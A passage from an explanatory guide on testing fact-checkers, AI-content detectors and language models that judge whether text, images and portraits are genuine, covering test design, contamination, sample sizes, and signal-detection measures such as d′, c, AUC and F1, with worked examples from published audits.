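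In text, the most common shortcut is style. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) reviews several experiments on this. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) used a language model to rewrite fake news in the style of reputable outlets, which lowered detectors' scores on a common performance measure by up to 38%. Su and colleagues (2023) found that fake-news detectors flagged AI-written fake stories more readily than human-written ones, and also flagged real stories that an AI had paraphrased. Those detectors were apparently responding to AI writing style, though their task was to find falsehoods.

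If AI wrote all the false stories in a test and people wrote all the true ones, nobody could spot this mistake from the scores. The solution is to fill all four combinations:

| | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| **True story** | Fact-checker should pass | Fact-checker should pass |
| **False story** | Fact-checker should flag | Fact-checker should flag |

An accurate fact-checker will give similar results in both columns, but a detector of AI writing should flag the stories in the right-hand column and pass those in the left, whether or not the stories are true.

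The simplest way to match topic and length is to build the set in pairs. For each genuine photograph, the tester can write a description of the scene and have an image generator produce a fake from it. For each true news story, the tester can write a false one of the same length about the same people. If the false version is a rewrite of the true one, the tester should also rewrite the true one, because otherwise the judge may only be detecting which text was rewritten. People who don't know which stories are true can then rate how plausible each one sounds, and the tester can pair up stories with similar ratings.

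The fakes should also come from several generators, because the same tool can score very differently depending on which generator made them. Google's SynthID site could appear almost perfect on a set made entirely with Gemini, but it would probably catch almost nothing on a set made entirely with Grok.

Before running the judge, the tester can check for leftover shortcuts by trying to sort the genuine items from the fakes using only facts such as file size, word count, publication date and topic. If half the items are fake and a simple rule based on word count sorts 70% of the items correctly, a judge's score of 75% is little evidence of discernment.

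### Report false alarms for each group

A detector can have a low false-alarm rate overall but a high one for a particular group. Suppose a university tests a detector on 1,000 essays that students wrote themselves, 900 by native English speakers and 100 by non-native speakers. The detector flags 2% of the native speakers' essays and 30% of the non-native speakers' essays. That makes 48 false alarms (18 and 30), or 4.8% overall, which is far below the rate for non-native speakers.

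Published accuracy figures rarely help here. According to NewsGuard, the detection company ScamAI gives a general figure of "95.3% detection accuracy" on its website and adds that accuracy varies with media type and attack technique. A buyer would still need to know how often the tool flags genuine items of the kind they plan to check.

Lai's study is a good example of a test by group. Lai tested whether language models are more likely to reject true entertainment news than true hard news, meaning reports on public affairs such as politics and crime. Lai took both groups of articles from GossipCop, part of a public dataset of real and fake news, so that differences between datasets couldn't explain the result. The models received only the text of each article and couldn't look anything up.

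DeepSeek-V3.2's false-alarm rate was 10.1 percentage points higher on entertainment news, and GPT-5.2's was 8.8 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference. Developers have since released newer models, so the exact gaps may no longer hold. Because the models differed, a tester still has to check each judge rather than assume they all share a bias.

The cause is less clear. When Lai had true entertainment articles rewritten in the style of hard news, with the core claims unchanged, the verdicts changed only slightly and not consistently, so tone can't be the whole explanation. In a sample of the false alarms, models often treated claims about people's private lives as impossible to verify, or treated entertainment journalism as a weaker source. Telling DeepSeek that it was an entertainment-news fact-checker cut its false alarms by about half without a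 detectable drop in the fakes it caught, but the same approach did little for GPT-5.2. One weakness of the study is that DeepSeek, one of the judges, also sorted the articles into genres, though two people checked its sorting on a sample of 400 articles.

The best-known warning about bias against a group of writers comes from text detectors. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated, but they made few errors on essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors of that period looked for predictable wording, which is common both in AI text and in writing by people with a limited English vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays,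 the detectors flagged far fewer of them, even though AI had now altered the text.

That study is now mainly of historical interest, and its two groups of writers were poorly matched, differing in age, country and essay topic as well as native language. In *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*, Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024) built detectors for essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. These detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. So the bias isn't inevitable, but results from detectors designed for one exam don't show that the commercial products universities buy are unbiased. A university should still test its own detector on essays by its own students.

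Each group needs fakes as well as genuine items. If a judge flags true entertainment stories more often than true political ones, it may be worse at judging entertainment news or more suspicious of it. If it also flags fake entertainment stories more often than fake political ones, that would point towards suspicion. If it flags them equally or less often, that would suggest it is worse at telling true entertainment stories from fake ones.

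### Decide how many items to use

Hive passed all 15 genuine photographs in the audit by Blachez and colleagues, but a judge with a fairly high false-alarm rate could also do that by luck. The rule of three is a simple way to calculate how high the rate could be.

Call the judge's true false-alarm rate p. The chance that it passes one genuine item is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect record would happen only 5% of the time:

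(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

For 15 items, the rule gives 3/15, or 20%, and the exact figure is 18%. Hive's perfect record on 15 photographs therefore can't rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly one in five.

| Genuine items, all passed | Upper bound by the rule of three | Exact upper bound |
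|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20% | 18.1% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The tester can also use the rule in reverse to decide how many genuine items to include. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate will wrongly flag about 100 essays a year at a university that checks 10,000 honest ones. If that is the most the university can tolerate, the test needs at least 300 genuine essays, and the detector has to accept all of them as genuine. One false alarm raises the upper bound on the false-alarm rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n, so a test that allows for a few errors has to be larger.

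When errors are more common, the tester should report a range around the rate. Ten false alarms on 100 genuine items, as in the invented example of the discerning judge, give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 17%. Comparing groups takes more items. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a false-alarm rate of 10% in one group and 20% in another, the tester needs about 200 genuine items in each. The tester should therefore choose a few important groups at the start, because dividing a small set into a dozen groups afterwards will produce differences by chance.

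These calculations assume that the items are independent. Fifteen photographs from one camera on one afternoon are closer to a single item, because whatever fools the judge once will probably fool it again. Asking about the same item several times doesn't help much either. Chomnalez and Marchl's 40 answers per chatbot came from 20 videos, so their sample size for generalizing to other videos was 20.

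The number of fakes also matters because it determines how precisely the test measures the hit rate. An even split between genuine items and fakes is a sensible default, and it doesn't have to match the share of fakes the judge will see in use.

### Keep out items the model already knows

A judge can get an item right because its training data included the answer, a problem researchers call contamination. Famous fakes are especially risky because a language model may have been trained on both the fake and articles debunking it. GossipCop, the collection Lai used, has been public since at least 2020, so the models may have been trained on some of its articles. If they had memorized more about political events than about celebrity news, this could also explain part of the gap between the two genres.

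A judge that can search the web can look up the answer soon after a fact-check is published, even if it never saw the item in training. In a test published in August 2026, the charity Full Fact asked chatbots about each claim just before publishing its own fact-check, and again afterwards. Every model that had been wrong about the fake Ryanair window corrected itself after the article appeared. Grok and one Gemini model used the fact-checks to correct themselves about AI-generated images of Earth supposedly taken from the Artemis II moon mission, but two other Gemini models kept giving wrong information. A tester who takes items from published fact-checks is therefore partly measuring whether a judge can find the fact-check. That skill is useful, but it doesn't help in the first hours of a rumor, before anyone has written a fact-check.

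Asking before publication is a strength of this test, but Full Fact describes no set of true claims or correctly captioned genuine pictures. Some of the footage was real, such as a fire in Saudi Arabia that Grok placed in Tel Aviv, but it came with a false story. Full Fact also doesn't say how many questions it asked, so we can't calculate an error rate from the 39 major errors.

The test shows that widely used models can make serious mistakes about claims that are spreading now, but like NPR's propaganda test, it can't show whether they can tell true claims from false ones. A few of the errors were denials of true claims, which a chatbot that denied everything would also make. Grok denied that Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales, and later claimed that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

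OpenAI also objected that Full Fact had used its developer interface rather than the ordinary ChatGPT, and had often supplied links to social media posts rather than the images themselves. A model that couldn't open a link would have judged only the wording of the question. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact-checks of the claims were already online, so the result doesn't show how its website would have responded before they were published.

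The best protection against contamination is new material that has never been online, such as commissioned photographs and fakes made for the test. If that is too expensive, the tester can record when each item first appeared and compare the judge's scores on items from before and after the end of its training data. A sharp drop on the newer items suggests that the judge relied on memory, although claims about recent events are also harder to judge anyway. For chatbots with web access, saving the list of pages that each answer relied on helps separate cases in which the chatbot examined the item from those in which it found a published verdict.

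Once a test set is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or not. A tester who expects to evaluate future versions of a model should publish a few sample items and keep the rest private. Testing a company's chatbot still sends the private items to that company, so the tester should also check whether the terms of service let the company train on them.

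## Computing discernment from verdicts and ratings

Running a judge on the test set gives the tester a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. If one judge catches more fakes but another flags fewer genuine items, these rates alone don't show which judge is better at telling fakes from genuine items. Signal detection theory converts the rates into d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), an estimate of that ability, and c, an estimate of the judge's readiness to flag. If the judge also rates how suspicious each item is, the tester can plot its performance at every threshold.

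### The formulas for d′ and c

Signal detection theory models the judge's suspicion as two overlapping bell curves, one for genuine items and one for fakes. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example that fits an authenticity judge well. Suppose genuine items raise an average suspicion of 0 and fakes an average of 2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. A judge that flags everything above 0.5 catches 93.32% of the fakes and wrongly flags 30.85% of the genuine items.

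A tester usually can't observe the judge's suspicion directly, so it has to be inferred from the two rates. The function z does this by converting a share into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(16%) is about −1.

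In the example, z(93.32%) is 1.5, which means that the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations below the average fake. z(30.85%) is −0.5, so the threshold is 0.5 above the average genuine item. The two averages are therefore 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 standard deviations apart, and this distance is d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The criterion c is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the threshold. Here the midpoint is 1 and the threshold is 0.5, so c is −0.5 and the judge leans towards "fake". The general formula is:

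c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of c. Readers of published values should check both the sign convention and which class the researchers treated as the signal.

In Excel, with the hit rate in cell A1 and the false-alarm rate in B1, =NORM.S.INV(A1)-NORM.S.INV(B1) gives d′ and =-(NORM.S.INV(A1)+NORM.S.INV(B1))/2 gives c. The invented judge with 85 hits and 10 false alarms per 100 has a d′ of 2.32 and a c of +0.12, a very slight lean towards "genuine". A judge with no lean either way (c = 0) gets 69% of items right when d′ is 1, 84% when it is 2 and 93% when it is 3.

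Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on genuine items and on fakes, is simpler to use than d′, but it depends on the threshold, like the accuracy scores in Wixted's face test, where both people have a d′ of about 2. The z function accounts for gains getting harder near 100%. Under the theory, raising hits from 84% to 98% takes about the same shift in threshold as raising false alarms from 16% to 50%.

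### Correcting rates of 0% and 100%

The formulas break down if a judge flags every fake or passes every genuine item, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. This happens often on short tests. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total:

corrected hit rate = (hits + 0.5) / (fake items + 1)

corrected false-alarm rate = (false alarms + 0.5) / (genuine items + 1)

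A judge that catches all 15 fakes then gets a hit rate of 15.5/16, or 96.9%. The adjustment is sensible because, by the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on that judge's true miss rate is still about 20%.

*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compared this log-linear correction with another common one, which changes only rates of exactly 0% or 100%. In simulations with a known d′, the log-linear estimates were usually closer to the true value and always erred on the low side, while the other correction could err in either direction. With a true d′ of 3, a false-alarm rate of 5% and 100 trials, the log-linear estimates averaged 2.98 and the other correction's averaged 3.12. Both corrections were less accurate when the judge strongly favored one verdict.

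The tester should apply the log-linear correction to every judge in a comparison, including those with no extreme rates. Correcting only the perfect scores would shrink the gap between a judge that caught all 15 fakes and one that caught 14.

The correction also caps d′ at a value that depends on the size of the test. A perfect judge scores 3.73 on a test with 15 fakes and 15 genuine items, and 5.16 on one with 100 of each. The always-flag judge gets a d′ of 0 on both tests, but its c is −1.86 on the smaller test and −2.58 on the larger. Extreme values are therefore not comparable between tests of different sizes.

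### Five image detectors on the same photographs

NewsGuard's May 2026 audit suits these formulas because it tested five detectors on both authentic and altered images. Blachez and colleagues chose 15 authentic images of the Iran war from sources such as Reuters, the Associated Press and Google Earth. They then used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to alter five images each in ways that changed the meaning, for example by adding a missile strike on a ship or smoke over a nuclear facility. They used the free or cheapest version of each detector and counted a likelihood of 50% or more as a flag.

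NewsGuard published the counts. The values of d′ and c in the table are new calculations from those counts, with the log-linear correction.

| Tool | Hits, out of 15 altered images | False alarms, out of 15 genuine images | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 15 | 1 | 3.18 | −0.27 |
| ZeroGPT | 14 | 3 | 2.09 | −0.27 |
| ScamAI | 12 | 6 | 1.01 | −0.27 |
| Sightengine | 5 | 0 | 1.46 | +1.13 |
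| Hive, if it had 9 hits | 9 | 0 | 2.10 | +0.81 |
| Hive, if it had 11 hits | 11 | 0 | 2.44 | +0.64 |

Hive has two rows because NewsGuard's article gives two inconsistent figures for its hits. One is nine, which is 60% of 15, and the other is 73.33%, which would be 11.

ScamAI's row can be checked by hand. Its corrected hit rate is 12.5/16, or 78.1%, and its corrected false-alarm rate is 6.5/16, or 40.6%. The corresponding z values are 0.776 and −0.237. Their difference is d′, so d′ = 0.776 − (−0.237) = 1.01, and c is minus half their sum, so c = −(0.776 − 0.237)/2 = −0.27.

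Sightengine ties with Hive for the fewest false alarms, but it missed two-thirds of the altered images. ScamAI ranks third by hits and Sightengine last, but ScamAI flagged 40% of the genuine photographs. Ranked by d′, AI or Not comes first and ScamAI last.

AI or Not, ZeroGPT and ScamAI all have almost the same c, and they flagged similar numbers of images overall (16, 17 and 18 out of 30). This is surprising because NewsGuard's headline finding was that some tools often call real photographs fake, and ScamAI did so most often. ScamAI made more false alarms mainly because it was worse at telling real photographs from fakes, rather than because it flagged too readily. Raising its threshold would cut the false alarms, but it would also reduce the hits, and its hit rate has little room to fall. Sightengine did better than ScamAI on d′, but its threshold for flagging was very high.

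NewsGuard also reports that the five tools flagged an average of 13.33% of the genuine images. This average describes none of the tools well, because their individual rates were 0%, 0%, 7%, 20% and 40%.

With only 15 images of each kind, these estimates have wide margins of error. If Sightengine had flagged one genuine photograph, its d′ would have been 0.92 instead of 1.46, and it would have come last. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.9 for ScamAI and 0.1 to 2.8 for Sightengine, so the test can't establish which is better. The interval for AI or Not is about 1.7 to 4.7, which makes its lead over ScamAI harder to explain by luck, though the size of that lead is very uncertain. The intervals are also approximate. Miller, at the University of Otago, found that the formula is quite accurate with at least 50 to 100 trials per condition, far more than NewsGuard's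 15.

### Photographs with light edits

NewsGuard also had the AI tools improve the lighting of each photograph and blur unnecessary background elements. ScamAI flagged 93% of these lightly edited versions, AI or Not 87% and ZeroGPT 80%, while Hive and Sightengine each flagged 27%. Those flags are hits if "fake" means altered by AI, but most people would call them false alarms if "fake" means misleading.

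The choice of definition has a large effect on d′:

| Tool | Light edits left out | Light edits count as fake | Light edits count as genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 3.18 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| ZeroGPT | 2.09 | 1.83 | 1.32 |
| ScamAI | 1.01 | 1.29 | 0.36 |
| Sightengine | 1.46 | 1.36 | 0.66 |
| Hive, if it had 9 hits | 2.10 | 1.70 | 1.29 |
| Hive, if it had 11 hits | 2.44 | 1.86 | 1.64 |

ScamAI is the only tool that improves when light edits count as fake. This fits what its co-founder, Dennis Ng, told NewsGuard, which is that the company classifies a real image as manipulated if the model detects any AI filter on it. Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, said that its base model is meant to flag fully generated or heavily edited images, and that the company has more advanced models for lighter edits. The two companies' scores aren't directly comparable because their tools are meant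 to detect different things.

The last column is the most relevant for someone who wants to know whether a news photograph is misleading. AI or Not still leads, but its false-alarm rate rises from 7% on untouched photographs to 47% on the two groups combined. The 47% reflects a mix in which half of the genuine photographs have had a light AI edit, because NewsGuard tested equal numbers of each. A newsroom can estimate its own rate by weighting each group's rate by that group's share of the genuine photographs it receives.

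Users who try several tools may also get conflicting answers. At least one tool disagreed with the rest on 35 of the 45 images. Some of this disagreement comes from differences in ability, but even equally able tools will disagree about an image if its level of suspicion falls between their thresholds.

### From ratings to an ROC curve

Many judges can give a rating as well as a verdict. Hive's verdict on the Netanyahu café video came with a probability of 96.9%, and a chatbot can rate its suspicion from 1 to 7 if the tester asks. Reducing these ratings to verdicts loses information, because items rated 4 and 7 may both be labeled "fake". With the ratings, the tester can calculate the hit rate and false-alarm rate at any threshold.

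Suppose a judge rates each item from 1 (certainly genuine) to 7 (certainly fake). The tester first counts only the 7s as flags and calculates both rates, then does the same for the 6s and 7s, then for everything from 5 up, and so on until every item is a flag. Each step gives one pair of rates. The table shows these pairs for an imaginary judge with a d′ of 1. The figures come from *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2024), with the paper's scale reversed so that high ratings mean "fake".

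| Ratings that count as flags | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 only | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 6 and up | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 5 and up | 50.0% | 15.9% |
| 4 and up | 84.1% | 50.0% |
| 3 and up | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 2 and up | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

The tester then plots each pair as a point, with the false-alarm rate along the bottom and the hit rate up the side, and joins the points, starting from zero on both axes. This is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. A judge that guesses produces a diagonal line from the bottom left to the top right, since it flags fakes and genuine items at the same rate. The better the judge, the more the curve bows towards the top left corner, which represents catching every fake with no false alarms. If the judge becomes more or less ready to flag items, the points move along the curve but the curve doesn't change.

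The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes the curve in one number. To calculate it, the tester divides the area into vertical strips between neighboring points. Each strip's width is the increase in the false-alarm rate, and its height is the average of the two hit rates. Between "5 and up" and "4 and up", for example, the width is 0.341 and the average height is 0.671, so the area is 0.229. The strips' areas add up to an AUC of 0.743.

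The smooth curve for a d′ of 1 has a slightly larger area, 0.760, because the straight lines between the points run below it. Stanislaw and Todorov note that this method generally underestimates ability. The underestimate is small with seven ratings but larger with three, so a tester should use a fairly fine scale.

AUC can also be understood without a graph, as the chance that a judge gives a random fake a more suspicious rating than a random genuine item, with a tie counting as half. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) shows this for medical diagnosis, where the comparison is between a random patient with the disease and a random patient without it. Suppose a judge gives three fakes suspicion scores of 90, 70 and 40, and three genuine items scores of 60, 30 and 10. The fake has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except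 the fake at 40 and the genuine item at 60, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89.

An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the AUC is well below 0.5, the tester should first check whether they have read a "probability real" as a "probability fake". The judge can also be rating fakes as more likely to be real than the real items. In pilot work for *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), four commercial language models judged whether German chat messages came from students or from AI, and rated their confidence. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings gave AUCs between 0.20 and 0.34, depending on the prompt, so it usually rated the students' messages as more AI-like than the AI's. Laubrock points out that a bias towards answering "human" can't explain this, because such a bias affects both kinds of message alike.

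### The trouble with average ratings

A more obvious way to use ratings is to subtract the average suspicion of genuine items from the average suspicion of fakes, but this gap is not a reliable measure of discernment. If fakes average 5 and genuine items average 3, the gap is 2. Higham and colleagues show that the gap can change greatly while ability stays the same.

They imagine people rating the truth of headlines from 1 to 7. In all three cases, the bell curves for true and false headlines are one standard deviation apart, so discernment stays the same while the use of the scale changes. In the first case, people spread their ratings across the scale, and the average ratings for true and false headlines differ by 0.997. In the second, they want more evidence before giving a high rating, and the difference rises to 1.184. In the third, they favor neither end but mostly answer 1 or 7, and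 the difference is 2.180.

In the third case, if one headline seems somewhat true and another somewhat false, a cautious person might rate them 5 and 3, while someone who prefers extreme ratings would rate them 7 and 1. Both have drawn the same distinction, but the second person's gap is three times as large.

Across the three cases, AUC varied by only 0.019. The variation comes from joining the points with straight lines, since the underlying curve is the same each time. AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it doesn't matter whether a judge labels its most suspicious items 7, 95% or "very likely fake".

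AI judges could easily run into this problem. If a new version of a chatbot rated items 1 or 7 where the old version chose 3 or 5, its discernment, measured by average ratings, might appear to double even though only its style of answering had changed. The same flaw has contributed to disputes over whether games meant to teach people to spot misinformation work.

### What a single threshold can hide

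AUC requires ratings, while d′ needs only one pair of rates. But d′ assumes that suspicion follows two bell curves with equal spreads, and one pair of rates isn't enough to test that assumption.

In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026) trained three detectors of AI text and tested them on short news articles, 1,199 written by people and 3,597 written by AI from the same headlines. They flagged any article with a score above 0.5. The table adds d′ and c, calculated from their counts with the log-linear correction.

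| Detector and training data | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, trained on HC3 Plus | 46% | 0.08% | 2.92 | +1.56 | 0.896 |
| RoBERTa, trained on HC3 Plus | 99.7% | 43.4% | 2.92 | −1.29 | 0.806 |
| RoBERTa, trained on artem9k | 48% | 0.08% | 2.97 | +1.54 | 0.995 |

The three detectors have practically equal d′, but the third's AUC is close to perfect and the second's is mediocre. The first and third made nearly the same number of errors of each kind, so nobody could have distinguished them by their verdicts alone. Their scores differ, however. Lowering the third detector's threshold would catch nearly all the AI articles and add a few more false alarms. The first detector's scores for AI and human articles overlap much more, so lowering its threshold would add more false alarms.

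The second detector's AUC is low for another reason. Its verdicts alone would give an AUC of 0.78, and its scores raise this only to 0.806, so a high score means little more than one just above the threshold. The formula for d′ assumes that scores separate the items much better than these do.

Unequal spreads are a common way for the assumption to fail. For instance, fakes may vary more than genuine items if some are obvious and others almost flawless. A tester who has ratings can check this by plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) for every threshold. If both distributions are bell curves, the points fall on a straight line. Its slope is the spread for genuine items divided by the spread for fakes, so a slope of 1 means equal spreads.

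In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran this check on three small language models, testing how well their confidence separated their right answers to factual questions from their wrong ones. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions and as low as 0.52. The slopes for authenticity judges may differ, since recognizing one's own mistakes is a different task from recognizing fakes, but the result is a reason not to assume equal spreads.

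When spreads are unequal, d′ changes with the threshold. Suppose the slope is 0.6 and a judge has a d′ of 2.0 at a cautious threshold that catches half the fakes. If the judge lowers its threshold until it flags half the genuine items, its d′ drops to 1.2, although its ability hasn't changed. The usual remedy is a measure called dₐ, which takes the slope s into account:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

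With a slope of 1, dₐ equals d′, and Sightengine leads ScamAI in NewsGuard's audit by 1.46 to 1.01. With a slope of 0.6, ScamAI would lead by 1.11 to 0.87. ScamAI also leads on balanced accuracy, by 70% to 67%. NewsGuard's verdicts aren't enough to estimate the real slope, so the order of these two tools depends on an assumption as well as on chance. The percentages that NewsGuard converted into verdicts would have allowed a check of that assumption, but only a rough one because there were so few images.

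### Curves that cross

AUC has a weakness of its own, because it averages over every threshold, including ones that nobody would use. Take two invented text detectors:

| | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | Hit rate at 20% false alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 60% | 80% | 0.86 |
| Detector B | 20% | 98% | 0.90 |

The ROC curves of detectors A and B cross, so neither is better at every false-alarm rate. Detector B has the higher AUC, but a university that can't accept a false-alarm rate above 1% would catch three times as many AI-written essays with detector A. A newsroom that checks every flag and can accept a 20% false-alarm rate would prefer detector B.

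Recent tests of text detectors deal with this in two ways. *ARB* (2026) uses the hit rate at a 1% false-alarm rate as its main measure and AUC as a secondary one, because a detector can have a respectable AUC and still catch almost no AI text at that rate. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) keeps AUC but gives more weight to low false-alarm rates, with the weight halving by the time the rate reaches 5%. The first measure is easier to explain to a university committee, but it requires a large test set. With 100 genuine essays, 1% is a single essay, so one odd essay could decide the result.

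Plotting the curves is the simplest safeguard. If one judge's curve is above the other's throughout, that judge is better at any threshold. If the curves cross, the tester has to say which false-alarm rates are acceptable before deciding which judge is better.

### A good AUC at a bad threshold

Most people who use a judge see only its verdicts at the threshold the developer chose, not its ROC curve. AUC doesn't measure how good that threshold is.

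*REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud et al., 2026) tested image detectors on a large collection of real and AI-generated pictures. On the hardest part, the detector LASTED had an AUC of 0.81 but caught only 12% of the AI images at the default threshold of 0.5, because it scored nearly all images, real or not, below that. Another detector, EFFORT, wrongly flagged 59% of the real images.

Language models can have the same problem. In Laubrock's pilot, no model labeled more than 16% of the AI-written messages as AI under any prompt, so by verdicts alone they all looked poor at detecting AI. But Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings gave AUCs between 0.69 and 0.90, which means it could often tell which messages were more likely to come from AI, even though it rarely labeled them that way.

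Developers often report another score, F1, which does depend on the threshold. It combines the hit rate with precision, the share of flagged items that are really fake. With equal numbers of real and fake images, the formula is:

F1 = 2 × hit rate / (1 + hit rate + false-alarm rate)

F1 doesn't count genuine items correctly passed, so it favors judges that flag a lot. EFFORT had the second-highest F1 in that test, 0.68, despite its false alarms. DMID, the detector with the highest AUC (0.92), had an F1 of 0.63. The always-flag judge, with both rates at 100%, would have a higher F1 than DMID, at 2/3, or 0.67.

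Some judges return only verdicts, so there is only one point to plot. Gushchin and colleagues note that the AUC then equals balanced accuracy. This puts such judges at a disadvantage in a ranking by AUC. The invented judge with 85 hits and 10 false alarms per 100 would get an AUC of 0.875 from its verdicts alone. If it also gave ratings that followed the two bell curves, its AUC would be about 0.95. A table that lists both kinds of judge should therefore show which AUCs come from ratings and which from verdicts, along with each judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold its users will get.

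## Reading a full evaluation of nineteen models that judge portraits

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, tested 19 AI models that can read both images and text. They reported separate results for real and fake portraits, ran the test several times and compared the models with people. With these results, readers can check most of the study's claims against its own numbers, which makes it good for practising the measures.

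The genuine portraits were photographs from FFHQ, a public collection of faces. In July 2025, ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 each wrote a description of every photograph and generated a new portrait from that description, so "fake" here means fully AI-generated. The main test used one photograph and two fakes for each of 66 people, or 198 portraits in total. Each judge model first saw four labelled examples of other people. It then judged the portraits one at a time, giving a verdict, a confidence rating from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason. Fourteen models took the test in June 2026, and five newer ones took it in July.

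The human results come from an earlier online experiment with the same pool of portraits, reported in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026). Each person judged ten photographs and ten fakes. To match that even split, Kim and colleagues scored the models by balanced accuracy, since a plain percentage of correct answers would have given the fakes twice the weight of the photographs.

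### The ranking depends on the measure

The table shows six of the 19 models. Kim and colleagues published the balanced accuracies and some of the other figures, and the rest are new calculations from their percentages. The last column estimates what each model would score if it kept its d′ but had a criterion of zero.

| Model (company) | Fakes caught | Photographs flagged | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c | Balanced accuracy if c were 0 |
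|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 100% | 22.7% | 88.6% | 3.41 | −0.97 | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 96.2% | 68.2% | 64.0% | 1.27 | −1.10 | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 90.2% | 16.7% | 86.7% | 2.22 | −0.16 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 87.1% | 1.5% | 92.8% | 3.13 | +0.44 | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 78.8% | 4.5% | 87.1% | 2.42 | +0.42 | 88.6% |
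| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 18.2% | 1.5% | 58.3% | 1.11 | +1.45 | 71.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's balanced accuracy is almost 29 points higher than Opus 4.8's, but Opus would have scored nine points higher on a test with only fakes. Opus answered "AI" for 87% of all the portraits, including 45 of the 66 real photographs, while Sol answered "AI" for only one of those photographs.

Opus and Llama 4 Maverick are both fairly poor at telling real portraits from fake ones, with similar d′ values of 1.27 and 1.11. Opus caught nearly every fake while Maverick missed more than four-fifths of them, mostly because Opus flags portraits more readily.

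Opus also scored 22.7 points below Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model from the same company. By the last column's figures, Opus would still have trailed by about 13 points if both had been even-handed, so more than half of the gap reflects weaker discernment. The other ten points or so come from its readiness to flag.

The top two places are less certain. Sol leads on balanced accuracy and Fable 5 on d′, but a test on the individual portraits found no significant difference between them. The order on d′ could also depend on a single photograph. When Kim and colleagues reran Sol at its highest reasoning setting, it got one more photograph and two more fakes right. Its balanced accuracy rose from 92.8% to 94.3% and its d′ from 3.13 to about 3.63, which would put it ahead of Fable on d′. Nearly all of the rise in d′ comes from the one photograph, because getting it right took Sol from one false alarm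 to none.

### Recomputing the score for Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 caught all 132 fakes and flagged 15 of the 66 photographs. Its hit rate of 100% makes the log-linear correction necessary:

corrected hit rate = 132.5 / 133 = 99.6%, and z(99.6%) = 2.67

corrected false-alarm rate = 15.5 / 67 = 23.1%, and z(23.1%) = −0.73

These give a d′ of 3.41 and a c of −0.97, which match the published values.

With a criterion of zero, the threshold would be halfway between the two bell curves, 3.41/2 = 1.70 standard deviations from each average. About 95.6% of each curve would lie on the correct side, so Fable would judge about 95.6% of both the fakes and the photographs correctly. It would miss about six fakes that it now catches but clear about 12 photographs that it now flags. Balanced accuracy would rise from 88.6% to about 96%.

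This estimate assumes equal spreads. A perfect hit rate also gives little information about how far Fable's threshold lies below the typical fake. Kim and colleagues resampled the people in the portraits to get a 95% confidence interval of 3.10 to 3.75 for Fable's d′. But Fable missed no fakes, so no resample could contain a miss, and the interval reflects only the uncertainty about false alarms. By the rule of three, Fable's true miss rate could be as high as 2.3%, which would lower d′ to about 2.75.

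### How people compare

The human results follow a different pattern:

| Age group | Participants | Accuracy | Average d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20s | 764 | 88.5% | 2.33 |
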